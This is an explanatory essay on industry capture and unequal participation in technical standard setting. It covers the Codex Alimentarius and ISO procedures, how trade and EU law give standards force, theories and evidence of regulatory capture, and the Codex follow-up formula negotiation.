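# Industry capture and unequal participation in international technical standard setting

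## How food and ISO standards are made and why governments follow them

International technical standards are written agreements on how to make, test, label or manage something. They specify, for example, how much of a pesticide may remain on an apple, the size of a freight container, or how a factory tracks its environmental effects. Committees write the standards, and many committee members work for companies that will have to follow them or hope to use them to sell products. Companies and rich countries can also afford to send more people than consumer groups and poor countries can. Critics have therefore long suspected industry capture, in which an industry steadily steers rules away from the public interest they exist to serve and towards its own. This suspicion now extends to the committees that write standards for artificial intelligence.

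Strictly speaking, a participant has influenced a standard only if the adopted text would have been different without them, so a meeting full of company experts does not prove capture. To look for influence, one has to know who may propose a standard, who drafts it, who comments and who decides. The two organisations that matter most here are the Codex Alimentarius Commission, in which governments adopt food standards, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies whose standards cover subjects from machine parts to quality management.

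### A food standard on its way through Codex

"Codex Alimentarius" is Latin for "food code". Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), set up the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the early 1960s to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Its members are 188 countries and the European Union, according to the Commission's *Who we are*.

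Under the rules in FAO and WHO's *Codex Alimentarius Commission Procedural Manual* (2023), a government that wants a worldwide standard for a cheese first writes a project document with the purpose, the scope and a timetable, which should not normally exceed five years. The Executive Committee, a small group with members from every region, checks the proposal against the Commission's priorities. The Commission then decides whether to open the work and which committee will do it, which completes the first of eight steps. A cheese would probably go to the Committee on Milk and Milk Products, which Codex has recently reactivated, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026).

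At Step 2 the Codex secretariat in Rome arranges a first draft, which may be based on text from outside bodies. For pesticide residues, the proposed limits come from a joint FAO and WHO panel of scientists. For milk products and cheeses, the secretariat circulates the recommendations of the International Dairy Federation, an organisation of the dairy sector. A sector's own organisation can therefore propose text before any government has commented on it, and this form of access would not show up in a count of who attends the later meetings.

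At Step 3, the secretariat sends the draft to all members and interested international organisations and asks for comments on every aspect, expressly including its effect on their economic interests. At Step 4, the committee considers the comments and amends the text. The Commission may then adopt it as a "draft standard" at Step 5. A second round of comments (Step 6) and a second committee discussion (Step 7) follow. At Step 8, the Commission decides whether the text becomes a Codex standard. It may also return a draft to an earlier step, or skip the second round when the matter is urgent. The Commission must seek consensus and may vote only if that fails. The 2026 edition of the manual revised some of the procedure's definitions and wording, but the Codex Alimentarius Commission's current summary, *About Codex texts*, still includes the eight steps.

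Each member country has one representative, who may bring alternates and advisers, and the country chooses them and pays for their travel. Company staff can attend as part of this delegation. A British minister told Parliament that officials led the delegation and that people from industry or consumer organisations joined it as advisers where appropriate (Hansard, 1991). Consumers Union (1998), an American consumer organisation, noted that industry representatives regularly served as non-governmental members of the United States delegation, and asked for equal treatment of public interest groups. An undated FAO list of participants, apparently for a Codex session, includes two representatives of Brazil's National Confederation of Industry along with officials from the health ministry.

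Industry groups can also take part as observers, which may speak and submit comments but not vote. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Observers* lists 246 of them, including 171 non-governmental organisations. These include trade federations, such as CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers, as well as consumer associations and scientific societies. An organisation that has no official relations with FAO or WHO must apply for observer status, and the Executive Committee advises the heads of the two agencies on whether to admit it.

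An adviser is probably better placed than an observer. An adviser can work on the national position before the meeting and, with the chair's permission, speak for the country during it. An observer has to wait until the chair has called on members. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Information for delegates* also describes practices that reward preparation. A delegation generally speaks once on an issue, for a minute or two. Comments that arrive after the deadline usually circulate only in their original language, and the meeting may not fully consider them. The official report does not usually attribute views to named delegations, so anyone trying to trace a sentence in a standard to the party that wanted it usually has to rely on written comments and interviews.

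### An ISO standard from survey to publication

ISO, founded in 1947 and based in Geneva, is a private association under Swiss law that admits one national standards body per country. *Case study of Regulatory Co-operation* (Dupendant, 2016) gives the most useful short account of how ISO works, though its author was an intern there at the time. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, writes international standards for electrical technology. ISO and the IEC run a joint committee on information technology, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes standards on artificial intelligence.

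A company cannot join ISO. Its employees take part through their national body, usually by sitting on a "mirror committee", which follows one ISO committee and works out the country's position. The national body can also appoint them as experts to the international working group that drafts the text. A national body can join an ISO committee as a participating member (P-member), which commits to taking an active part and voting on drafts, or as an observing member, which follows the work and may comment. International associations can take part as "liaison organisations", much like the observers in Codex. Dupendant counted 702 of them in 2015, and the Codex Commission itself had this status in 22 ISO committees.

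The recent revision of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management systems, shows the sequence. It began with a survey of users in 2021. According to TÜV Rheinland, a company that certifies organisations against the standard, the results led to a decision to make only minor adjustments. Existing users had therefore narrowed the scope before drafting began. This is ordinary practice in ISO, but it is also a reason to look for influence at the earliest stage. A working group of experts, led by a convenor, started drafting in September 2023.

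*ISO 14001 Revision 2026*, by DQS, another certifier, gives the later dates. A draft for comments came out in February 2025, and the enquiry draft, which ISO calls a Draft International Standard, followed in June. At that stage all full members of ISO, not only those on the committee, may comment and vote, and they consult interested parties at home. ISO issued the final draft on 5 January 2026 and the finished standard in mid-April, about two and a half years after the working group had started. The British national body published its own edition, BS EN ISO 14001, on 15 April (BSI, 2026). The three prefixes mark a British, a European and an international standard with the same core text.

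In ISO, work on a wholly new subject needs a formal proposal first, and national bodies normally have 12 weeks to vote on it, according to rules excerpted by the Japanese standards association (JSA, 2026). When BSI asked the British public about a proposed standard on the life cycle of AI systems, it first asked whether there was a verified market need. A food proposal in Codex has to pass a test of public priorities that governments have agreed among themselves, whereas the first requirement in ISO is demand from prospective users, which companies are well placed to show.

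ISO and IEC have since tightened the procedure. An ISO director told committees that from 5 October 2026 every project must belong to a working group and reach approval within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year for an international standard (Rossi, 2026, *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*). The change makes it easier to see which experts are responsible for a draft, but it also puts a body with few staff at a greater disadvantage if it is slow to participate.

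The experts in the working group must agree first, and then the national bodies must. At both stages, "consensus" means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues by an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and the chair often has to judge whether consensus exists.

### How voluntary texts acquire force

A Codex text becomes binding only when a country writes it into its own law, and governments and firms may decline to use an ISO standard. Both kinds of standard get most of their force from trade law.

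The members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) accepted two agreements relevant to standards when they founded it in 1995. One of them, the *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement)*, covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from risks such as pests and contaminants in food. It requires governments to base these rules on international standards where they exist, and it names the Codex standards as the ones to use for food safety. A rule that conforms to the Codex standard is presumed lawful. If a government sets a stricter limit that keeps out another country's exports, the exporting country can bring a case, in which the Codex limit is the starting benchmark.

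The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) does something similar for other product rules, including much food labelling. Governments must use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety. Unlike the SPS Agreement, the TBT Agreement doesn't list the bodies whose standards count. Some scholars, including Dupendant, argue that ISO standards qualify and that the agreement has in effect made them a source of international law.

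Critics conclude that a standard meant as a minimum can work as a ceiling. When a country's limit is stricter than the Codex limit, exporters lose sales, so their governments have reason to bring a WTO complaint. A laxer limit shuts out nobody's goods, and the consumers who bear the extra risk cannot bring one. Countries are therefore pressed mainly to loosen strict limits, and an industry that secures a lenient Codex limit benefits in every importing country at once.

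Article 3.3 of the SPS Agreement, however, lets a government protect its people more strictly than the international standard would "if there is a scientific justification", or if it has chosen a higher level of protection and meets the agreement's requirements on risk assessment. The dispute over hormones in beef tested this provision. The European Community had banned meat from cattle treated with certain growth hormones, although Codex standards allowed most of them. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government has a right of its own to choose a higher level of protection, and that departing from Codex does not by itself put the burden of proof on that government. The European Community still lost, because its ban was not based on a sufficient risk assessment.

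So the Codex standard acts as a ceiling more because a stricter rule is expensive to defend than because the law forbids one. A government can set a stricter rule if it has the toxicologists, data and trade lawyers to defend it, but one without them will find it safer to copy the Codex figure, whatever its own preferences. The agreement also requires members to take a full part in Codex, though only "within the limits of their resources", and the countries with the fewest resources for a legal defence often also have the fewest for committee work.

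Governments also give standards force at home by citing them in legislation. Dupendant distinguishes a dated reference, which fixes one edition, from an undated one, which always refers to the latest edition. Dupendant argues that neither delegates power to ISO, since the regulator can remove the reference at any time. This is legally correct, but in practice an undated reference allows a committee's revision to change what companies must do unless an official notices and objects.

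Some standards need little government backing. Many customers, for example, expect their suppliers to hold an ISO 14001 certificate. According to DQS, every certificate holder has until 30 April 2029 to move to the 2026 edition.

### The European route

European Union law is tied to standards more tightly than trade law is. EU product laws typically state essential requirements in general terms, such as that a machine must be safe, and leave the technical detail to standards. The European Commission requests these from the European standards organisations, chiefly CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, whose members are again national bodies. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows such a harmonised standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another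 method, but it must then show for itself that the method meets those requirements, and few companies want that expense.

This European presumption protects a company against the regulator, whereas the one in the SPS Agreement protects a government against other governments. A company therefore benefits more from the European rule and has more to gain from influencing the wording of the standards behind it.

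European and international standards often have the same text. Under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, CEN and ISO can divide work and approve a standard in parallel. European bodies can also adopt a finished international standard later, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how organisations manage their use of AI. The international version appeared in December 2023, more than three years after work had begun, according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. DIN, the German national body, took public comments on the European version until February 2026. Its notice for *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) lists a working group of JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI, as responsible in Europe. By May, the Slovenian body, SIST, had published it as a national standard, *Information technology* (2026). A standard adopted this way creates a presumption of compliance with the EU's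 AI Act only if the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

### Who holds the decision

The members of Codex are states, so a government that dislikes a draft can oppose it in its own name. An official speaks for the country, and a parliament or a newspaper can ask the ministry why it supported a text, even if a company's adviser helped to write the ministry's brief. In ISO, CEN and CENELEC, national standards bodies decide, and many of them are private or semi-public. A government that dislikes an ISO draft has to persuade its national body first. Dupendant counts about 80% of ISO's members as governmental or public entities, and most of the private ones have some formal tie to their government. But the private minority includes the American, British and German bodies, which are among the most active, and even a state-owned body commonly takes its position from a mirror committee on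 which companies sit.

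## What industry capture means and how it can be shown

A mirror committee full of company staff may reach a biased national position or a sound one. Whether its work counts as capture depends on the definition, which scholars have debated for half a century. The economist George Stigler started the modern debate in 1971 by arguing that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article, though it has since become the usual name for the idea.

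*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulation as captured when it is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". One bad clause in a standard therefore does not count as capture. The industry consists of the companies that must meet the standard or hope to sell under it, and it may be only part of a trade, such as the large manufacturers but not their small rivals.

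Capture differs from corruption, which involves a bribe or some other improper favour, though people often confuse the two. Berman argues in *Industry, Regulatory Capture and Transnational Standard Setting* that capture in standard setting often comes about legally, through one-sided information when a body makes its decisions. Lobbying is an attempt to persuade, and it may fail, or the lobbyist may be right. An engineer from a valve company who explains that a proposed test would destroy the valve is contributing expertise, even if the company saves money when the committee drops the test. Under-representation means only that someone is missing. Consumer groups may stay away because they cannot afford the flights, even though no company has done anything to keep them out.

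### Carpenter and Moss's test

Carpenter and Moss argue that a researcher has to do three things to show capture. The first is to define the public interest in a way that others could prove wrong. The second is to show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. The third is to show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

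Evidence that an industry had a motive to capture its regulator does not show that capture occurred. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' regulator, because the Commission would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have since quoted the letter as evidence of early capture. As Carpenter and Moss note, it shows only what one interested observer expected.

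Showing that an industry benefited from a decision is also not enough to prove capture. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters. The decision protected existing stations from new competitors and became a textbook case of capture. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that Moss and a co-author found no sign of improper pressure from the broadcasters in the historical record. They also found that every major interest group, including listeners, supported the decision, so the stations would probably have got the same result if they had done nothing.

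The public interest is harder to define. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, finds no working definition of it in the literature and instead uses the goals that the legislature set for the agency. Codex standards can similarly be judged against Codex's founding aims, and harmonised standards against the European law they have to serve. An ISO standard that no government has cited can be judged against little more than its own statement of scope, so an argument about whether it was captured can easily become one about its purpose.

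Intent is the hardest part to prove, because companies seldom write down that a proposal will harm the public, and many of their experts sincerely believe that it won't. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, but they think false findings of capture are currently the bigger problem. A workable compromise for standards is to require evidence that companies sought the change, such as a written comment asking for it, but not that they knew it was harmful.

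Shapiro would presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the policies that industry favours, leaving the agency to defend its choices. The reasoning is that protective laws aim for the greatest reasonable protection, while the companies they regulate usually want less. This fits limits on pesticide residues better than the dimensions of freight containers, which companies themselves wanted standardised. Consistent agreement with industry is a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence that capture has occurred.

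Whether an agency counts as captured can depend on the test used. Shapiro treats the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, as a clear example of capture. Moss and Carpenter cite Christopher Carrigan's finding that some of the pressure in industry's favour came from voters and elected legislators, who had given the agency conflicting aims.

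Much looser standards of proof are common in debates about AI. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* sorted the contents of 100 news articles into 27 patterns of "corporate capture" and counted 249 cases. The patterns are a useful guide to how companies reportedly try to shape policy, but a count of press reports can't establish that those efforts changed any rule. Who makes the accusation also matters. In *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, Yackee (2022) uses data on 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration to argue that the losers in policy disputes apply the label differently from the winners. A complaint from the losing side is therefore weak evidence unless something else supports it.

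### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no rule, or with a completely new one.

Suppose that a limit on a contaminant would prevent €100 million of harm a year and cost €40 million to meet, a net gain of €60 million. If industry pressure weakens the limit so that it prevents only €70 million of harm at the same cost, the net gain falls to €30 million, and capture is weak. If it prevents only €30 million of harm, the public loses €10 million a year by having the limit, and capture is strong. Whether capture is weak or strong therefore depends on the value of the original rule as well as on how hard the industry pushed. Even a small change can make a marginal standard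 worthless, whereas a very valuable one can be weakened a lot and still produce a net gain.

International standards complicate the comparison, because without them many countries would have rules of their own. A lenient Codex limit helps a country that had no limit before. It may harm a country with a stricter one, which has to defend its own limit in a trade dispute or give it up. The same standard could therefore be weakly captured for the first country and strongly captured for the second.

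Stigler and his followers worried mainly about companies that use regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken rules to save themselves money, has caused more of the alarm in recent decades. Companies can try to do both through standards, by asking for a lax safety limit or for a costly test that only large companies can afford.

### Information capture and representational capture

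Berman names two ways transnational standard setting can go wrong. *Information capture* occurs when regulators depend on industry for knowledge and this imbalance tilts the standard towards what industry prefers. *Representational capture* occurs when competing interests are so unevenly represented that the regulator hears only or mainly from industry and is more likely to adopt its view.

Information capture originally had a narrower meaning. Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) used the term for excessive information that gives someone control over a decision. US agencies must consider every comment they receive, and commenters don't have to be brief. Well-funded participants can therefore keep sending technical material, and groups with less money eventually stop reading it and drop out. Wagner thinks this can happen even when nobody is trying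 to manipulate the process, so some cases fall outside Carpenter and Moss's definition.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of information capture in 2,664 comments on 40 US government dockets about AI. Among comments of equal length, those from civil society organisations had about 2.3 times as many citations as those from businesses, and those from universities had 2.4 times as many. This is evidence against the idea that companies win simply by citing more research in public. The study provides little evidence about unpublished data or private meetings. It also excluded reports attached to the comments, which might well contain large amounts of material, and did not measure whether any comment changed a rule.

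Representational capture has a different weakness as a concept, because the imbalance is easy to observe but its effect on the standard is not. Berman's example is a body now called the International Council for Harmonisation, in which drug regulators and the makers of patented medicines from the United States, the European Union and Japan wrote the requirements for approving new drugs. Regulators then applied these requirements to generic copies as well, at considerable cost to generic manufacturers, who were not represented. The imbalance plausibly harmed those manufacturers, but no one may have intended this, since the requirements were written for new drugs. Representational capture is best understood as a risk factor for capture, and counting participants cannot show that capture has occurred.

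### A ladder of proof

Claims that an industry has captured a standard are easier to judge if one separates the steps that lead from a list of delegates to that conclusion.

| Rung | What one has to show | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Industry holds a large share of the seats | Attendance lists, with each person's employer and source of funding |
| Control of the process | Industry staff lead the work, write the draft or supply the evidence | Names of convenors and drafters, the origin of the first draft, the sources of the data |
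| Change in the text | The wording moved towards what industry had asked for | Successive drafts, dated comments and the committee's responses |
| Departure from the public interest | The adopted wording serves the standard's purpose worse than an available alternative | A stated yardstick and independent evidence on health, safety, cost or competition |
| What would have happened otherwise | The committee would have adopted different wording without industry's action | Similar committees with less industry involvement, interviews, internal documents |

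Influence on a text can be good or bad, and it amounts to capture only if there is a pattern of departures from the public interest. The rungs also don't have to be climbed in order. A company with nobody at the meetings may have supplied the first draft, and if that draft already contained everything the company wanted, comparing later versions will reveal no change.

In one of the better studies of US rule-making, Wagner and two co-authors, whose results Shapiro summarises, examined 39 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on hazardous air pollutants. Businesses filed an average of 81% of the comments on each rule. Before the agency published a proposal, they had an average of 84 informal contacts with it, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. The EPA then made changes on about half of the significant issues, and 83% of these changes weakened the rule. There were more weakening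 changes where industry had commented more.

This is strong evidence that industry was present and that the text changed, and the early contacts suggest that industry had some control over the process. But companies may have commented most on the proposals with the most mistakes, which a good regulator would have changed anyway. Shapiro also cites studies that found no such advantage for business. Carpenter (2013), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, lists other reasons an outcome might match industry's wishes, including that the public wanted the same thing.

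### Three hypothetical committees

A committee on screw threads might consist entirely of people who work for manufacturers. They choose dimensions that let bolts from one factory fit nuts from another. Industry controls the process and has influenced every line of the standard. If the threads are strong, cheap to make and free for anyone to use, the standard does not depart from the public interest, so this is not capture. It would be capture if the members had knowingly chosen a shape for which only one of them held the patent.

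Suppose a committee on food packaging has equal numbers of members from companies, consumer groups, universities and governments. It has to decide how much of a chemical may pass into food, and the only measurements are one company's unpublished data. The committee is balanced by headcount, but a single participant controls the evidence. If the data are sound, the committee depends on the company but has not been captured. If the company left out its worst results to get a higher limit, its own action has moved the text away from the public interest, and a habit of doing so would be capture. Nobody can tell these cases apart without seeing the raw data or repeating the measurements.

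In the last case, a committee on product labels invites everyone, but only manufacturers come, and they write a label that suits them and tells shoppers very little. There are ordinary reasons for other groups to stay away. Engstrom (2013) describes how concentrated and diffuse costs and benefits create unequal stakes, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives limited resources and lack of awareness as common reasons why few academics and civil society groups take part in JTC 21. Berman would see a risk of representational capture here, and Shapiro would presume capture if the same thing kept happening. On Carpenter and Moss's test, it is capture if the manufacturers knew the label would mislead people and repeatedly used the other groups' absence to get it through. If they put forward their own needs and expected others to object, it is under-representation with a bad result. Shoppers are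 equally badly informed in both cases, so a committee has reason to bring in the missing groups without waiting for proof of intent.

### Should companies write the standards they follow?

The case for industry participation is strong. Companies often know better than any regulator how their products are made and how they fail, and Berman attributes their growing role to this gap in expertise. Companies also have to apply the standards. A laboratory test that takes six months may seem excellent but be useless for a product that changes every three months. Most international standards are voluntary, so companies can ignore an unworkable one, and it then protects nobody.

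Moss and Carpenter cite work by Nolan McCarty, who showed that in complex fields a regulator may have to rely on industry's information in ways that favour industry, and that the public may still do better than under a ban or no regulation. In the formal model in *Regulatory capture and quality*, a company that has some chance of shifting the regulator's preferences has more reason to produce useful information, so making the regulator completely immune to capture is not generally the best policy. Companies also disagree with one another. The buyers of a component, for example, may want a stricter standard than its makers and can be as well informed.

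Critics can accept nearly all of this and reply that it justifies consulting companies, but not giving them a majority of the seats. An engineer can explain in a written comment or at a hearing why a test is unworkable, and the committee can change the test without giving the engineer's employer a vote. Knowing how to make a product doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much risk its users should bear. Codex Alimentarius' *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?* relies on a similar division of roles, in which observers contribute expert views and technical knowledge and member governments' delegations make the final decisions.

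I think the critics are right about majorities, because the case for expertise, as it stands, does not depend on outvoting everyone else.

Removing industry's majority would not end the dependence on companies. Industry observers in Codex have no vote, yet companies can still influence the text through national delegations and first drafts. The packaging committee had balanced seats but still had to trust one company's figures. A committee that wants independent judgement therefore needs both a fair distribution of votes and someone outside the industry who can check the data and has time to read the drafts.

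## Industry in the Codex food committees: attendance and effects on the text

Codex committees attach a list of participants to each session's report, usually with each person's employer, and several groups of researchers have used these lists to count the company staff who attended. Finding out what those people changed is much harder. The most useful evidence comes from two long negotiations, one over milk formula for older babies and toddlers and the other over front-of-package nutrition labels. In both, governments and observers put many of their demands in writing, so researchers can compare those demands with what Codex adopted.

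### Who attends

The first count to attract wide attention was *Cracking the Codex*, a report for the National Food Alliance, a British coalition of campaign groups. *Diet for a Corporate Planet* (Avery, 1993) gives its figures for the committees that met between 1989 and 1991. People from industry made up 26% of all participants. Their share was a third in the committee on pesticide residues, 41% in the one on additives and contaminants, and 47% in the one on nutrition. Of the 660 industry participants, 445 came as members of national delegations. Among the delegation members who did not work for a government, 81% came from industry and 1% from public interest groups. Nestlé had 30 people in national delegations, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30 representatives.

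A Nestlé spokesperson told Avery that it was logical for governments to ask the largest food company for help. An American official said that many scientists in the US delegations "just happen to be from industry". These are reasonable explanations of why company experts attended, but they don't explain why almost nobody from a consumer group did. The official himself supported bringing in more consumer representatives.

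Klotz (2018), in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius*, uses data from more than 850 committee meetings between 1963 and 2015. Before 1995, when the WTO agreements came into force, states sent an average of 974 delegates a year and non-governmental organisations sent 103. After that, the averages were 2,449 and 366. Companies had more to gain or lose from a Codex standard after 1995, which may well be why attendance grew. But the number of states taking part also nearly doubled, and Klotz's preliminary analysis does not separate the causes. It also counts trade associations and consumer groups together as non-governmental organisations, although Klotz notes that most of these organisations are in effect industry associations. In the committee on pesticide residues, one international association of agrochemical makers sent an average of ten delegates, more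 than any government.

Researchers have paid most attention to the nutrition committee, which writes the standards for infant formula and baby food. About 68 national delegations attended each of its annual sessions from 2015 to 2019. Around 30 of them came from high-income countries and fewer than five from low-income countries, even though a Codex trust fund helps poorer members take part. In an average year the delegations had about 221 members in total. Of these, 63 worked for the food industry, 48 for health ministries, 82 for other ministries, such as agriculture or trade, and two or three for civil society groups. In at least four delegations, the only delegate came from the food industry.

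| Committee and period | Industry share of national delegates | Industry share of observers | Industry share of all participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committees, 1989–1991 | – | – | 26% |
| Nutrition, 1989–1991 | – | – | 47% |
| Nutrition, 2009–2019 | – | – | 42% |
| Nutrition, 2015–2019 | 28.5% | 70.8% | – |
| Food labelling, 2016–2023 | 16.1% | 63.1% or 84.2% | – |

Industry's share of the nutrition committee seems to have changed little in thirty years, although the categories differ slightly between counts. Civil society made up 1.1% of the committee's national delegates between 2015 and 2019.

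Regular attendance matters in a negotiation that lasts a decade. Between 2009 and 2019, 134 of Codex's 189 members attended the nutrition committee at least once, but only 37 came to nine or more of its 11 sessions. Thirty of these 37 regular attendees had people from the private sector in their delegations. On average, such people made up 73% of the French delegation and 68% of the German one.

For *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) counted participants at five sessions of the food labelling committee. The abstract gives industry's share of observers as 84.2% and civil society's as 12.2%, but the results section gives 63.1% and 9.1%, with intergovernmental organisations making up the rest. Excluding those organisations does not explain the difference, since it would raise the 63.1% to about 87%. On either figure,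 most observers came from industry. About two of the 214 or so national delegates came from civil society groups.

Boatwright and colleagues also found that when the committee met online in 2021, attendance rose by about half for most kinds of participant, but not for civil society. The price of flights therefore cannot be the only reason so few consumer and health groups take part. They also need staff time to follow a technical file for years, which an online meeting does not provide.

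These counts probably miss some industry participants. At the nutrition committee's 2019 session, Vietnam listed 11 delegates without naming their employers. An internet search identified five of them as industry staff, bringing the industry total to 12 in a delegation of 21. Another five remained unidentified. People also change roles. One Brazilian participant represented a university in some years and, in others, the International Life Sciences Institute, which a former Coca-Cola executive founded.

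A headcount can also exaggerate influence, because a delegation of 21 has one vote, just like a delegation of one. The number of delegations that include a company's people may be more revealing. According to Boatwright and colleagues, people from Abbott, which makes infant formula, sat in the delegations of 17 countries at the labelling committee, and people from Coca-Cola sat in those of 16. A company with people in that many delegations can make the same argument to each government before any of them speaks at the meeting.

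### How company data become evidence

Much of what a committee knows about a product comes from its manufacturer. For pesticides, the joint FAO and WHO panel that proposes residue limits works largely from company studies, because manufacturers must test their products to get them approved for sale. An official of the European pesticide makers' association told Avery that industry provided "almost all the data used" and should therefore send many representatives, so that regulators could question the people who knew the data.

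In the same article, the British food policy scholar Erik Millstone objected that the evidence is often incomplete and comes from laboratory animals, which are a poor guide to the effects on people. He also argued that even perfect data would not settle how much risk is acceptable, which he regarded as a social question. This second objection would still apply if a public laboratory had done every test. The first calls for a recheck of the data. The studies of Codex attendance did not include one, so they cannot show whether dependence on company data has made the limits laxer.

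Industry influences nutrition standards less directly. The committee can ask a joint FAO and WHO expert body for advice, but governments can also submit evidence themselves, and this often matches what industry groups have submitted. After New Zealand proposed revising the standard for follow-up formula, an international group of experts published *Compositional requirements of follow up formula for use in infancy*. Nestlé, Danone, Abbott and other formula makers had funded the work. The manufacturers' association, International Special Dietary Foods Industries (ISDI), then cited the group's recommendations to support a low protein minimum, and several governments cited them to support a high carbohydrate limit. Industry-funded figures like these look like independent expert opinion by the time they reach the committee.

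The figures can be correct even though industry funded the work. The European Food Safety Authority, a public agency, also supported less protein than the old standard required. But where no public body has done comparable work, a delegation from a small country has little evidence with which to challenge the industry-funded paper.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023) contains "guidance upper levels" for nutrients that lack enough information for a proper risk assessment. The committee derived these levels from infants' nutritional needs and from "an established history of apparent safe use". Only a product already on the market can have such a history, so the levels for new products are based partly on existing recipes. Under the standard, however, manufacturers should not treat the levels as targets.

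### Ten years on follow-up formula

Follow-up formula is a breast-milk substitute for babies aged 6 to 12 months, who are starting to eat other food. Companies sell similar drinks for children aged 1 to 3, often as toddler milk. WHO has long considered these products unnecessary, but sales have grown rapidly since the 1980s. Codex adopted its first standard for them in 1987, and New Zealand proposed a revision in 2010. The Commission adopted the new text on 28 November 2023, after more than ten years of work in the nutrition committee (Jukes, 2023, *Revisions to Standard for Follow up Formula adopted*).

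Poorer countries often copy Codex standards into national law, but richer ones consult them too. FSANZ, the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, considered in *Supporting Document 1* (2026) whether to keep its own rules on the composition of formula for young children or align them with the Codex standard.

Manufacturers commonly put a 1 on their infant formula, a 2 on the follow-up formula and a 3 on the toddler drink, in packages that otherwise look much alike. An advertisement for the second product also promotes the first, even in countries that ban advertising for infant formula. WHO calls this cross-promotion and issued guidance against it in 2016. Helen Keller International, a health charity, gave the committee evidence of the practice from Cambodia, Nepal, Senegal and Tanzania. Kenya and Tanzania said similar labels had led to babies drinking formula unsuitable for them.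 India, Nigeria and Sudan were among the countries that supported a ban on cross-promotion.

The United States replied that Codex had no definition of cross-promotion and that a ban could create unnecessary barriers to trade. ISDI called the draft rule on text, images and colours very subjective. The EU, France and the United States also opposed any reference to the World Health Assembly resolution that dealt with the guidance. They pointed out that the Assembly, WHO's governing body, had only "welcomed with appreciation" the guidance and had not approved it.

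The committee at first accepted a ban on cross-promotion. In 2019, after the food labelling committee had also noted that the term was undefined, Australia proposed different wording, and 11 delegations that had supported the ban agreed to remove the term. The committee still prohibited text, images, statements and numbers that would link formula for older infants to other products. Opponents of the ban removed a term that would have tied the standard to WHO's guidance, but supporters kept much of the ban in practice.

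The labelling dispute also provides a rough check on whether delegations with company staff are more likely to take a pro-industry position. Among delegations that took a side, 15 of the 21 with at least one industry member opposed the stricter rules (71%), compared with eight of the 20 without (40%). The company staff may not have caused this difference, because countries that export large amounts of milk powder and formula have reason both to invite companies and to resist labelling rules.

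Some individual delegations also do not fit the pattern. The EU had no industry delegates but opposed the ban. Switzerland, Nestlé's home country, supported the ban until 2019, although people from the private sector made up 59% of its delegation on average. Burkina Faso and Mali, which had attacked cross-promotion as a commercial strategy, gave way in 2019 even though their delegations included only government officials.

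The standard mentions the World Health Assembly's resolutions only in its preamble, which says they "may provide further guidance to countries". Costa Rica, Panama and the United States objected even to this and entered reservations about parts of the preamble, which put their disagreement on record without blocking the standard (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2023). All delegations supported adoption, whereas the Commission's votes on growth hormones and on ractopamine, a feed additive, were narrow.

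The 1987 standard required between 3.0 and 5.5 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories. Later research suggested that this was too much and that high protein intake in infancy raises the risk of obesity. The new range for older infants is 1.8 to 3.0 grams.

Industry was divided over protein limits. The International Dairy Federation and several milk-exporting countries wanted a higher maximum, arguing that milk is healthy and that such levels had long been in use without apparent harm. ISDI wanted a lower minimum and cited a figure of 1.65 grams. Health advocates were also divided. Norway supported a lower maximum because of the risks of too much protein, while Kenya and Tanzania worried about a low minimum because some parents water down the formula and their babies' other food contains little protein.

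The dairy federation failed to get its higher maximum. ISDI got part of what it wanted, because a footnote allows a minimum between 1.6 and 1.8 grams for some products based on milk protein. A national or regional authority must assess these products on clinical evidence. ISDI, with support from Malaysia and Vietnam, had asked the committee to require only that the lower level be "scientifically substantiated", which would have let manufacturers skip clinical trials, but the committee refused. The International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), which campaigns against the marketing of formula, had wanted assessments to be independent of manufacturers. The footnote gives the decision to a public authority but does not say who should run or pay for the trials, so manufacturers will probably supply much of the evidence here too.

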